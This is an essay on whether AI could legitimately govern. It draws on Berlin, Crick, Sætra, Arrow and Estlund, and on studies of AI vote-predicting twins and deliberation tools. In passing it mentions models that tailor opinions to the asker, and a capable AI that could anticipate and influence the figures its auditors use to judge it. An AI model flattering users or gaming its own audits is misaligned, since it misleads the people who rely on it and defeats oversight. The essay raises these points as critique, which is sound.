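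An AI system can't choose between policies without some measure of how much a death matters compared with a flooded home or a night on the street, and no forecast contains that. This argument would apply even to a system that worked perfectly. Politics involves choosing between goals that people rank differently, and no fact settles which goal should take priority. An AI's advantage over people lies in establishing facts and finding the means to a given goal, so that advantage, however large, doesn't answer political questions.

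### One budget and two sets of weights

One way to compare unlike things is to give each a weight and add up the points. Suppose one council member counts preventing a death as 100 points, protecting a home as 1 and providing a night of shelter as 0.005, while another uses 50, 1 and 0.01.

| Project | Effect | First member's score | Second member's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Prevents 2 deaths | 200 | 100 |
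| Flood barrier | Protects 150 homes | 150 | 150 |
| Shelter | Provides 20,000 nights | 100 | 200 |

The first member chooses the clinic and the second chooses the shelter, though neither made an arithmetic mistake or misread a forecast. A third member, who counts a death as 60 and a night as 0.006, gets scores of 120, 150 and 120 and chooses the barrier.

Anyone who prefers the clinic to the shelter must think that preventing one death is worth more than 10,000 nights of shelter. Under the first member's weights it is worth 20,000 nights, and under the second's, 5,000. A model could calculate the threshold of 10,000, which would help the council, since few members would have thought of the choice in those terms. But it can't work out from the forecasts whether the city should value preventing a death at more or less than that.

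If the council doesn't set the weights, whoever trained or instructed the model does, and the choice is just as political. Suppose the council only asks for the "best" project and the model recommends the shelter. That recommendation implies that a death counts for less than 10,000 nights, even if the model doesn't mention this in its reasons.

The scoring method involves further choices. Adding up points counts the last night of shelter the same as the first, and a holiday cottage the same as a family's only home. The 20,000 nights could mean 55 people housed all year or 200 people housed through 100 winter nights, and a council member might care a great deal about the difference. Another might think the city promised the barrier after the last flood, and that nobody should weigh a promise in points.

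### Agreed ends and disputed ends

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin drew the distinction behind this argument in his 1958 Oxford lecture, *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969). He argued that people who agree on ends have only questions of means left, and that these are technical questions that "experts or machines" can settle, much as engineers settle theirs. Anyone who expects reason or revolution to end disagreement about ends must therefore, in his view, expect political questions to become technical ones. Berlin finds this hope in the French thinker Saint-Simon, who wanted the administration of things to replace the government of persons. Victor Miller's wish for a city hall without bias or self-interest is similar in some ways.

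Berlin thought this agreement would never come, because liberty, equality, justice and security are each worth having for their own sake, and more of one can mean less of another. He regarded this as a necessary truth that more knowledge could not change, and argued that clear-cut answers would be impossible even in a world of wholly good and rational people with clear ideas. If he was right, a model far more intelligent than the council would still have to choose between the clinic and the shelter.

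Berlin also denied that all values fit on one scale. He wrote that assuming they do means treating moral decision as something "a slide rule could, in principle, perform" (a slide rule was the engineer's calculator of the time). On this view, the table of scores is already a distortion. Yet the city has to fund something, and whatever it funds will imply some ranking of deaths, homes and nights, at least in this case. Berlin could accept that, because he thought people do choose between ultimate values, and that their choices come from deep moral convictions that are part of who they are. He rejected only the idea that they find the answer on a scale that existed before they chose.

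Ends and means are harder to separate than the lecture suggests. *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) offers traffic control as a modest example of technical government by AI. A system could adjust lights and speed limits to improve the flow of traffic while minimising casualties, but those two goals can conflict. Suppose a higher limit on one road saves 10,000 drivers two minutes each on 250 working days a year, but causes one more serious injury a year. The drivers save about 83,000 hours a year in total, and somebody has to decide whether that is worth the injury.

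Disagreements about means often involve another end in this way. Two residents who both want fewer burglaries may disagree about street cameras because one of them cares more about privacy. Berlin himself drew the boundary more widely in *Why Are These Books Neglected?* (1963), his review of a book by the political theorist Bernard Crick. He attributes to Crick the assumption that politics needs differences about ends *or* means. If that is the better account, even a city with a single agreed goal could have politics.

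### Politics as conciliation

Bernard Crick's *In Defence of Politics* (1962) starts from groups with competing interests. Its first chapter, which michaelgheller reproduces in *Bernard Crick wrote*, defines politics as conciliating the differing interests in a community by giving each a share of power in proportion to its importance to the community's welfare and survival. Politics puts rival claims on scarce resources into some order. A tyrant can also keep order by frightening others into accepting his choices.

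This adds to Berlin's point, because interests can conflict even when values don't. Two families who need the same council flat may agree on every moral question, but only one of them can have it. People who live by the river have good reason to want the flood barrier, whatever their values.

Crick then asks, as a supporter of AI government would, why a good ruler couldn't do all this without the muddle of politics. He answers with Aristotle's view that a perfectly just man ought to be king, but that such a man is unlikely to appear and anyone with the slightest flaw needs restraint. This objection is practical, so it leaves room in theory for a flawless machine. But a model that invents facts or adjusts its opinions to the person asking has more than a slight flaw, so by Aristotle's standard it would need restraint.

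Another part of Crick's argument doesn't depend on the ruler's flaws. He argues that the common good is the process of reconciling people's interests, rather than something that already exists for a clever enough person to discover. Gamble (2023) explains in *Book review forum marking the 60th anniversary of Bernard Crick’s In Defence* that nobody can determine the public interest without finding out what people want and how to reconcile those wants. Crick concluded that no knowledge available to human beings would let them do without politics.

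Negotiation over the three projects shows what he meant. The river residents might agree to wait a year for their barrier if the city pays for their flood insurance in the meantime and puts them first in the next budget. This deal wasn't among the three options, so no set of weights could have selected it. The residents may not have known they would accept it until somebody offered it.

A model could also propose such a deal, and perhaps find a better one. It could hold conversations with 50,000 residents, which weakens one of Crick's practical points, that an autocrat has few reliable ways of knowing what is going on. But Crick also wanted rival groups to have enough power that the ruler has to listen to them. Residents who can only submit their views to a model don't have that power. If the model starts to give less weight to people by the river, they can't vote against its budget or withdraw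 their support.

Barry (1980), summarised in *Liberalism vs. Politics*, objects that Crick hides the coercion in all political activity by identifying politics with freedom. The shelter's supporters may lose the vote after a long and fair debate and still have to pay taxes for the clinic. Gamble finds the book provocative but short of historical examples and hard cases. Crick's definition also gives each group power in proportion to its importance, but groups seldom agree about how important the others are. Politics therefore has no neutral method for setting these weights, any more than a machine does. Its advantage is that the people who have to live with the weights help set them and can demand different ones next year.

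### Wicked problems and the exam formula

In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two planning theorists at Berkeley, reached a similar conclusion from inside a technical profession. They called social policy problems "wicked", in contrast to tame ones such as finding checkmate in five moves, where anyone can tell whether a solution works. They argued that a society with many different values has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity, and that it makes no sense to call a solution optimal "unless severe qualifications are imposed first".

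The council's weights are a qualification of this kind. Once everyone accepts 100, 1 and 0.005, simple arithmetic shows that the clinic is the optimal project. Until then, "optimal" has no definite meaning. Later work also supports the remark about equity, by proving that common measures of fairness conflict whenever groups differ.

With wicked problems, people also often find out what they want only when they see a proposed solution. This happened with England's calculated exam grades in 2020. Ministers chose the goal, stable overall results, and left Ofqual's statisticians to work out how to achieve it, which is roughly the division of labour that supporters of technical government recommend. The government abandoned that goal once the public saw what it meant for individual students.

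A better formula might have reduced some of the anger, but no formula could have both kept results stable and accepted every teacher's judgment of every student. Someone had to choose which aim to give up, and ministers made that choice before seeing the results, then changed it once they saw them.

An optimising system needs a goal function, a formula that scores each possible outcome. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) note in the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that there is no established science for choosing this function. They also argue that a one-dimensional goal grossly oversimplifies a society, and that a government run on data may neglect what it can't easily measure, such as trust or friendship.

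The complaint about one-dimensional goals is only partly convincing, since designers can include many measures, but each new measure needs a weight. A city with ten goals has to set nine relative weights, and these may change with circumstances. A night of shelter, for example, matters more in January than in June. Pournaras and colleagues also observe that automation works well in production and logistics but suits social systems less. One reason may be that a warehouse has an owner who can decide its purpose.

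### The magical decision box

Sætra gives the most useful defence of AI government because he accepts much of what Berlin and Crick say. His argument has three premises. The first is that a society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and that finding those values is the first purpose of politics. The second is that it should adopt the policies that do best by that standard. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and carrying out the best policies in certain areas, including science, engineering and complex social and economic questions. He concludes that AI should have the power to find and enact policies in those areas.

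The last premise is an assumption about the future, and Sætra says the paper is void if it never comes true. To keep the technology out of the discussion, he imagines that a society discovers a magical decision box. People give it information, constraints and goals, and it gives them decisions. Rigorous tests show that it serves the goals much better than human experts do, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it reasons. He asks whether the society should use it.

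Sætra considers five objections and thinks that none of them defeats the proposal:

- People may need full political participation to be satisfied. He replies that most people take little part in politics now, and that debates about basic values would be easier to join than debates about tax codes.
- People may not regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. They would have a part, he replies, because they would still set society's direction.
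- Computers perhaps shouldn't make decisions that affect people's lives and wellbeing. Taken literally, this would also rule out brake assistance in cars.
- Nobody may understand how the AI reached its decisions. Politicians already depend on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and they can judge a policy by its results.
- It may be unclear who is responsible. A society could hold the AI's producers responsible, or set up a human council to supervise the system.

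He attaches three conditions: people must keep control of society's basic goals through a democratic process, someone must monitor the system for bias and unintended effects, and there must be a backup. He calls the defence shallow partly because it leaves out questions such as discrimination and liberty. It also leaves open whether optimisation can solve wicked problems at all.

Sætra's technocracy therefore separates political questions from technical ones, rather than turning one into the other. People decide the values and the box decides the policies. The proposal depends on that separation being possible, and the example of the three projects suggests that it is harder than it sounds. Suppose the city's residents debate fundamental values at length and agree that lives, homes and shelter all matter. The box still can't choose a project until they also agree on weights, and an argument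 over whether a death is worth 5,000 or 20,000 nights of shelter would be just as heated as an argument over the projects. It would probably also be harder to follow, because people can picture a clinic more easily than a numerical weight. A politics limited to basic values would be easier to understand, as Sætra expects, only while those values stay vague.

His best real example is the "AI Economist", which researchers built in 2020. It designed tax policies that raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulated economy, two goals usually thought to conflict. Suppose a country's average household has €40,000 a year and the poorest tenth of households have €12,000 each. An AI finds one tax plan that would raise those figures to €44,000 and €14,000, and another that would raise them to €42,000 and €17,000. Both plans improve on the present system by both measures, and a parliament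 that rejected both without a good reason would be failing its voters. But the first plan is better for the average household and the second is better for the poorest, and the AI's skill at finding the plans is no reason to prefer either one.

A better AI might find a third plan that improves on both. But eventually it would run out of plans that improve everything at once, and any further gain for one group would make another worse off. An AI can reduce the conflict and show exactly where it lies, which may do more good than most political reforms.

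According to a University of Oslo summary, Sætra has since argued that defenders of democracy may need new and stronger arguments for human involvement in politics, if it really is important. Berlin's argument only partly meets that need, because it shows that somebody has to choose between values but not why the residents should do so rather than a wise official.

### When the dispute is about facts

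Critics of the claim that politics chooses between goals can point out that many political arguments are really about facts. Suppose the model studies the shelter more closely and finds that the 20,000 nights would also prevent two deaths from cold. The shelter would then do everything the clinic does and provide the nights as well. It would score 300 with the first or second member's weights, well ahead of the other projects, and 240 with the third member's. All three would then agree on the shelter without changing their values.

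Nobody knows how many disputes are like this, but a council can test a particular one by asking each side what it would choose if the other side's forecasts were right. If people would change their minds, they disagree about facts, and a good model may help them a great deal. Otherwise, more research will only delay the decision.

Many disputes involve both technical and political questions. Before the Californian air-quality board voted on fees for gas furnaces, better forecasts of the illness prevented and the cost to households might have brought the two sides closer. The board would still have had to decide how much households should pay for cleaner air. Forecasters also have to judge what to count, and if they count hospital visits but not sleepless nights, they have already made part of the decision.

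This objection refutes the view that politics consists only of clashes of values. It strengthens the case for using AI to advise, because people who agree on the facts have less to argue about. But it adds little to the case for letting AI decide alone, because facts can't settle the disagreements that remain.

### Whether a model could choose the goals

Language models are not limited to facts and means, which is a more serious challenge to the premise that an AI's advantage lies there. A model can set out the arguments for the clinic and the shelter, point out that the council reasoned differently last year, and prompt a member to consider what they would think if the homeless people were relatives. Its training data includes an enormous record of people arguing about such things.

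Berlin's slide rule is a poor comparison for a modern chatbot. He thought that when principles conflict, people can't always state their reasons for choosing one, let alone turn those reasons into general rules. This is a problem for a program that gives each principle a fixed weight. A language model doesn't need explicit rules, so it may produce something close to the judgment Berlin had in mind. Sætra adds that nobody tests politicians' morality before they take office, so it would be odd to require such a test only of machines.

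In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe government as a craft that nobody can fully reduce to rules. For example, an adviser with excellent evidence fails if they present it at the wrong moment or to the wrong audience. They regard it as unresolved whether AI agents could master this craft, but argue that someone must be answerable for any decision that uses governing authority, however good the machine's output is.

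The premise is therefore shaky as a prediction about what models will be able to do, but easier to defend as a claim about what anyone could show. The society in Sætra's story trusts the box because it passed rigorous tests of how well it served goals that people had given it. Nobody could run the same test on a choice between goals, because the examiners would have to agree on whether the clinic or the shelter was the right choice before they could mark the model's answer right or wrong.

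This difficulty remains even if moral questions have correct answers, as many philosophers believe. A model might then find the correct ranking of deaths, homes and nights, but residents would have no good way to tell it from a persuasive wrong one. Current models give little reassurance, because their answers to political questions vary with the developer, the language and the apparent politics of the person asking. People's answers vary too, which is a reason to have many people decide together, but doesn't help identify one adviser, human or artificial, whose judgment should replace everyone else's.

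Some engineers and economists hope to avoid choosing values by having a system satisfy as many of people's preferences as it can. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, attributes this approach to an "optimizing mindset" and thinks it faces serious objections. An obvious one is that treating all preferences alike is itself a value judgment. A resident may want the shelter closed out of contempt for the people who sleep there, and someone must decide whether that preference counts. Using the weights that residents themselves give to deaths and homes is more appealing, but the city would then need a fair way to combine those weights.

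### Central banks and arbitrary weights

Governments already leave some contested decisions to experts. In many countries the central bank sets interest rates to keep inflation near a target, and parliament doesn't vote on each change. These decisions aren't neutral, since a higher rate helps people with savings and hurts people with large debts. A supporter of AI government may ask why an AI couldn't set a city's budget if economists can set interest rates.

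Central banking shows that elected politicians can choose a goal, give it to a body they don't control from day to day, and put up with the side effects. But the choice of goal was still political. Somebody decided that low inflation justified some unemployment, and a legislature can change the bank's instructions. The bank's task is also unusually well suited to delegation, because it has one main target, which the public can check against a figure published every month. A city budget has dozens of goals and no such figure. To give an AI instructions precise enough to leave it only technical questions, politicians would have to decide most of the budget themselves.

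Another reply is that people's weights are no better justified than a machine's. Officials rarely write theirs down and apply them inconsistently. A roads department might spend €10 million for each death it prevents while the health department spends €1 million. Moving €10 million from roads to health would then prevent ten deaths instead of one. A model that read every department's accounts could find hundreds of such gaps, and closing some of them would save lives without anyone changing their values.

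Even here, the model would have to be careful about calling a gap a mistake. The city might spend more on preventing road deaths because officials feel responsible for the dangers of roads the city built, a reason that appears nowhere in the accounts. Officials may also have simply repeated last year's budget without any reason, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

If all weights really are arbitrary, the reply supports the case against AI government, because an AI can't choose weights better than people can, and its superior intelligence gives it no claim to choose them. If some weights are better than others, supporters of AI government have to explain how anyone would know that the model had found the better ones.

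### Which parts a city could delegate

A city can still delegate a great deal. Most decisions have both political and technical parts. Finland restricts automated decisions to prewritten rules, which limits the machine to the technical parts but also forbids a model to decide many cases that nobody would dispute.

A city could try a more flexible rule, in which the council records the range of weights its members hold and the model decides only when every weight in that range leads to the same choice. In the example, members value preventing a death at between 5,000 and 20,000 nights of shelter. The choice between the clinic and the shelter depends on whether the figure is above 10,000, which is inside that range, so it goes to a vote. If the shelter offered only 4,000 nights, the clinic would be better for anyone who put the figure above 2,000. All the members do, so the model could choose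 the clinic without a vote.

This would save the council's time for the choices that divide it, and residents could see which weights the model had used. But the city would still have to decide whose weights define the range. Suppose a homeless man who has no seat on the council thinks preventing a death is worth 1,500 nights indoors. By his weights, the city should still choose the smaller shelter, so the decision seems technical only because the range leaves out his weights.

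## Whether an AI could combine citizens' preferences

Supporters of AI government can answer the argument from conflicting values by proposing that the city ask all its residents for their weights, including the homeless man whose weights it left out. The AI could then learn from residents how much a death matters compared with a night of shelter, rather than decide this itself, and fund the project that best fits what they want.

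The researcher César Hidalgo proposed a version of this in 2018, called augmented democracy. Each citizen would train a software agent, often called a digital twin, that could vote for them on individual proposals. Victor Miller wanted one chatbot to decide for all of Cheyenne, but under Hidalgo's plan each resident would control their own. Voters now mostly choose between parties, each with a bundle of policies, because few people have time to study every proposal. A twin could study the proposals for them, so a voter could support one party's plan for clinics and another's for taxes.

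Such a system has to find out what people want, predict what they would want on questions nobody has asked them, and combine the results into one decision. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others.

### Finding out what people want

The British government's Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry in about two hours, which shows how much AI can help with finding out what citizens want. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, analysing consultations by hand takes 75,000 days a year and costs £20 million in staff time.

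The government also compared Consult's sorting with that of two groups of experts. Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult, because it is easier to agree with either of two groups than with one. If a third group of experts agreed with each of the others 55% of the time, and all three agreed 35% of the time, the third group would agree with at least one of the others 75% of the time. The F1 score, which measures how well two sets of labels match on a scale from 0 to 1, is a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other, so Consult seems to sort about as well as experts do.

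Sorting the responses to a consultation still doesn't show what the public wants, because people choose whether to respond. Those who responded to the Independent Water Commission during its eight-week consultation in 2025 had heard about the review and cared enough to write. A campaign can also flood a consultation with responses, which is why Chris Schmitz, a researcher whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, suggests letting each citizen say only one thing.

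Themes also leave out trade-offs. A person who complains about sewage in a river hasn't said how much more they would pay for water to stop it. A chatbot could ask thousands of people that question in their own language. This would be better than a form with an empty box, though someone would still have to choose the questions.

### AI stand-ins for voters

No resident will answer questions about every item in a city budget, so a twin has to predict many of the answers. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested such predictions with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained six language models on half of the participants, using details such as age, education and political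 orientation, and had the models predict the other half's choices.

The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted people's choices correctly 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models did better than simply assuming that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. This supports Hidalgo's view that parties' bundles of policies match people's preferences poorly. But all six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for college-educated people than for others. Some predictions also changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were not ready for use in a real system.

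Predictions of people's choices can be more useful for a group than for one person, because individual errors may cancel out. The choices of a random 5% of the participants, about 13 people, explained only about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were among all 267. Adding predicted choices for some of the others raised this to about 75%.

Researchers have found similar results for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. *LLM Voting* (2024) describes a typical set-up, in which 180 AI voters and 180 people chose among the same 24 projects in Zurich, with a budget of 60,000 Swiss francs. *Generative AI voting* (2024) found that AI voters matched people's collective result better than they matched individual ballots.

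Errors cancel only if they fall on both sides. Suppose a model predicts men's votes with 85% accuracy, so it gets 150 of 1,000 wrong. If it wrongly assigns 75 votes to each party, the totals are still exactly right. If it wrongly assigns 125 to the Republicans and 25 to the Democrats, it overstates the Republican share of men's votes by 10 percentage points.

A recent test found errors of this size. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model predict the votes of thousands of Americans in three presidential elections from their race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. In the 2020 data, both models were right about 85% of the time, and Claude's overall vote share was only 3.1 points off. Its errors for some large groups were much bigger:

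| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| People with a high school education or less | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |

*Claude's predicted Democratic share minus the share the voters reported, in percentage points.*

Claude exaggerated the gap between men's and women's votes about threefold. Both models also overestimated the Democratic share of the Native American vote in 2020 by about 14 points, though the data included only 89 such voters. Asking again didn't help, because Claude gave the same answer in all five attempts for more than 99% of voters.

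Withholding a voter's gender cut Claude's largest gender error by 42% without making its predictions noticeably less accurate. But withholding race moved Claude's estimate of Black voters' Democratic share from within a point of the real figure to 18.5 points too low. Telling Claude not to under-represent the voter's racial community roughly doubled its error for Native Americans. Whoever chooses what information a twin gets about its owner therefore also influences which groups it misrepresents, and will not find the right choice by intuition.

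A real twin would know far more about its owner than six facts, but that may not be enough. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins built from extensive data on each person were still less accurate for some groups than for others. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, builds twins of Swiss parties from agents that represent individual lawmakers. Twins of organisations are even harder to check than twins of citizens, because a citizen can say when their twin is wrong, but a party's members may disagree about what the party thinks.

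Small errors matter most when stand-ins vote for people who stay at home. Suppose 4,000 of a town's 10,000 adults vote on the shelter and approve it by 2,100 to 1,900. The other 6,000 are evenly split, but the model underestimates their support by 3.1 percentage points. It records 2,814 of them for the shelter and 3,186 against, so the shelter loses by 172 votes instead of winning by 200.

### Three groups and three projects

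Even perfect predictions would leave the problem of combining them. Suppose the residents fall into three groups of equal size, which rank the city's three projects as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Clinic | Barrier | Shelter |
| River | Barrier | Shelter | Clinic |
| Centre | Shelter | Clinic | Barrier |

North and Centre prefer the clinic to the barrier, North and River prefer the barrier to the shelter, and River and Centre prefer the shelter to the clinic. Each resident's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so every project loses to another by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

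The council could vote on two projects and then put the winner against the third, but the order would decide the result. If it starts with the clinic and the barrier, the clinic wins and then loses to the shelter. In the other two orders, the project left out of the first vote also wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore get any of the three projects and truthfully report that a majority chose it in the final vote.

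The economist Kenneth Arrow wanted to know whether any other method would avoid such trouble. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, proved in 1950 that none can if it must also meet some reasonable-sounding conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version. It covers any method that turns the rankings of two or more people into one collective ranking of at least three options, possibly with ties. The conditions are:

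- The method works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, never a circle.
- If everyone prefers the clinic to the barrier, the collective ranking puts the clinic higher.
- No single person's preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- The collective order of the clinic and the barrier depends only on how people rank those two.

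No method meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs fails the consistency condition, as the three groups show. Giving points for each place avoids circles but breaks the last condition. Suppose each member of a council of five gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. Three members rank the projects clinic, barrier, shelter, and two rank them barrier, shelter, clinic. The barrier wins by 7 points to the clinic's 6. The two members then move the shelter to last place. The clinic now wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether it is better than the barrier.

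### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem would apply to an AI however intelligent it was, because the proof covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. The theorem also applies to elections, councils and parliaments, so it gives no reason to prefer politicians to a machine. The political scientist William Riker took it to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others think Arrow's conditions are too demanding.

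The theorem also doesn't show that circles are common. If the council is only deciding how many beds the shelter should have, most people will have a favourite number and like other numbers less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed that majority voting works when preferences fit this pattern. But no way of lining up the three projects makes everyone's preferences fit it, as Morreau points out about rankings of this kind in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

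An AI chatbot could also collect more information than a ballot does by asking residents how strongly they feel. This would offer a way around Arrow's theorem, which is limited to rankings because Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. The city would then have to decide whether one resident's "very important" equals another's, and residents who knew that strong feelings counted would have a reason to exaggerate.

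The theorem allows a city to pick a rule and accept its faults, but that choice is political. In the council of five, a majority vote would fund the clinic and the points system would fund the barrier. Arrow himself called his conditions "value judgments". He thought deciding which preferences count was also a value judgment, since there is no formal difference between a man's dislike of factory smoke on his land and his distaste for the religion of people on another continent. Even an AI that copied every resident's preferences perfectly would be making a political decision if it chose the rule itself. The city can reduce the problem by adopting the rule before anyone knows which projects it will favour.

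### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a system that performs all three tasks. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that the group might accept, and another predicts how each person would rank them. A standard voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

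*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them, but its revised statements gave minorities extra weight. Whether that extra weight is a fault or a protection depends on one's politics. The designers can adjust it by changing the voting rule, and an earlier version of the system could be set to consider only the person who disagreed most.

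These groups were much smaller than a city. Tessler and colleagues suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. Residents would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters, and they could inspect the statements at every level. But if a simple majority decided at each level, a view could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000 residents. A search for common ground should be less vulnerable to this, though nobody has yet shown how it would work at that size.

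Larger groups may also get blander statements. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this on a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, writes opinions and ranks proposed statements. Two AI models scored the winning statements from 1 to 5 for how directly a policymaker could act on them, and the averages were only 2.2 and 1.5. A model told to be specific wrote more practical statements, but they represented the users' views less well. In the city, "We should look after vulnerable people" may win wide support, but it doesn't help the city choose between the clinic and the shelter.

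Tessler and colleagues intend such statements as non-binding proposals that people can criticise, amend or reject. A statement can record where a group still disagrees. The Habermas Machine is therefore a good example of AI as an adviser and drafter, but weak evidence for letting an AI decide alone.

### When people change their minds

People form some of their views by arguing, and they accept compromises they would not have listed in advance. The river residents, for example, might accept flood insurance while they wait for their barrier. A system that collects and adds up the preferences people already have would miss these changes. The Habermas Machine's results support this objection. If groups were less divided after the exercise, a survey taken beforehand would have recorded opinions that some members soon gave up.

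This change of mind may not happen if agents hold the discussion for people. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes about a user didn't make the agent's opinions more distinctive, which suggests that the opinions partly reflected the model's own habits. Only eight of 91 users revised an opinion their agent submitted. The others may have been satisfied, but many had probably not looked. A revision also didn't show whether the agent had been wrong or the user had changed their mind.

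Elections are snapshots too, as defenders of digital twins can reply, and many people vote without discussing anything. But people can talk before an election and live with the result until the next one, which gives them reasons to reconsider. Defenders can also make the more ambitious claim that a twin could predict what its owner would believe after a good discussion. Nobody could check that prediction unless the owner had the discussion. A resident who opposes the shelter might find that their twin had voted for it because of arguments the resident had never heard.

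Deliberation can also be slow. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and other members of the public helped rewrite the American formula for allocating donated kidneys, which now weighs ten factors. Patients and doctors praised the result, but it took 20 years. The process combined deliberation with automation, since people debated the weights and a formula then applied them. AI mediation might make such a process much faster, but people might build less trust than they do when they meet, since users of the Habermas Machine never spoke to each other directly.

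A city could have each resident's twin draft a ballot, with reasons, that would count only if the resident confirmed it. If residents were as inactive as Habermolt's users, most drafts would go unconfirmed and turnout might be little higher than it is now. Counting unconfirmed drafts as votes would bring turnout close to 100%, but most of those votes would be a model's guesses.

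## Whether good decisions would give an AI the right to govern

Suppose Cheyenne gets a better version of the AI mayor that Victor Miller promised. It gets its facts right, treats every district fairly by the measure the council chose, ignores instructions hidden in documents and never breaks down. Most residents agree with how it weighs lives, homes and taxes. After five years, independent auditors find that it has governed better than any of the city's human mayors.

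An AI mayor might order a family out of their house so the city can demolish it for a flood channel. The channel would protect 150 other homes, no other route would work, the compensation is generous, and the family's lawyer can't find a mistake in the decision. The family can still ask what gives the mayor the right to take their house, and the quality of the decision may not answer that question.

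### Results and procedures

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* describes pure instrumentalism as the view that a way of deciding is legitimate to the extent that it achieves good results, such as less crime or greater wellbeing. Pure proceduralists think it is hard to know in advance which result is best, so they judge the process by which a decision is made, especially whether the people affected could understand it and contribute to it.

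Danaher thinks that either view leads to odd conclusions by itself. Judging only by results would let an inquiry treat a witness cruelly to get more accurate evidence, while judging only by procedure would let a respectful process justify a clearly terrible decision. He therefore counts both. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, adds that a coin toss is as fair as a vote, since everyone has the same lack of influence over the outcome. Hardly anyone would accept laws made by coin toss, so even democrats must expect voting to produce somewhat better decisions than chance.

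*Political Legitimacy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) sets out the philosopher Joseph Raz's more careful version of the view that authority rests on results. Raz holds that someone normally has authority over you if obeying them helps you act on reasons you already have. For example, residents who live uphill already have a reason not to flood their neighbours, but none of them can calculate how much water each garden should hold back. If the AI mayor can, its drainage rules may have authority over them. That authority wouldn't automatically extend to closing a school, because residents may have no shared reason that the mayor could help them act on.

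Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers Raz's approach the most promising route to legitimate AI government, because citizens don't have to follow the AI's reasoning as long as they can check its record. People can judge a central bank by comparing inflation with its target, but an AI far more capable than its auditors could anticipate and influence the figures they use. It might also be the only one able to tell whether those figures still measure what residents care about, so the auditors would need its help to judge it. The story of the perfect mayor hides this difficulty because it assumes that the auditors are right.

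### Why being right doesn't make one the boss

Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones. He denies that this knowledge gives them authority, by which he means the moral power to require things of others by commanding them. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government.

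Estlund's main example is religion. Even if one religion is true and its followers know important things that others don't, that doesn't entitle them to rule everyone else, because other people can reasonably doubt that they have the truth. He concludes that a claim to rule must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. He sets aside the objections of people who are crazy or vicious, or who believe that their race should rule. A resident of Cheyenne who suspects that the auditors measured the wrong things is none of these, so on Estlund's account the mayor's excellent record doesn't give it authority over that resident.

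The economist Bryan Caplan argued in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that Estlund was too easy on democracy, because majorities boss people around too. He asked whether it isn't more arrogant to do so without knowing better. Estlund replied in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that there can be legitimate bosses, and that he had rejected only "because I know best" as a reason for being one. Caplan still thought that reason was better than "because there are more of us", and suspected that Estlund's test of acceptability was close to a circular defence of democracy.

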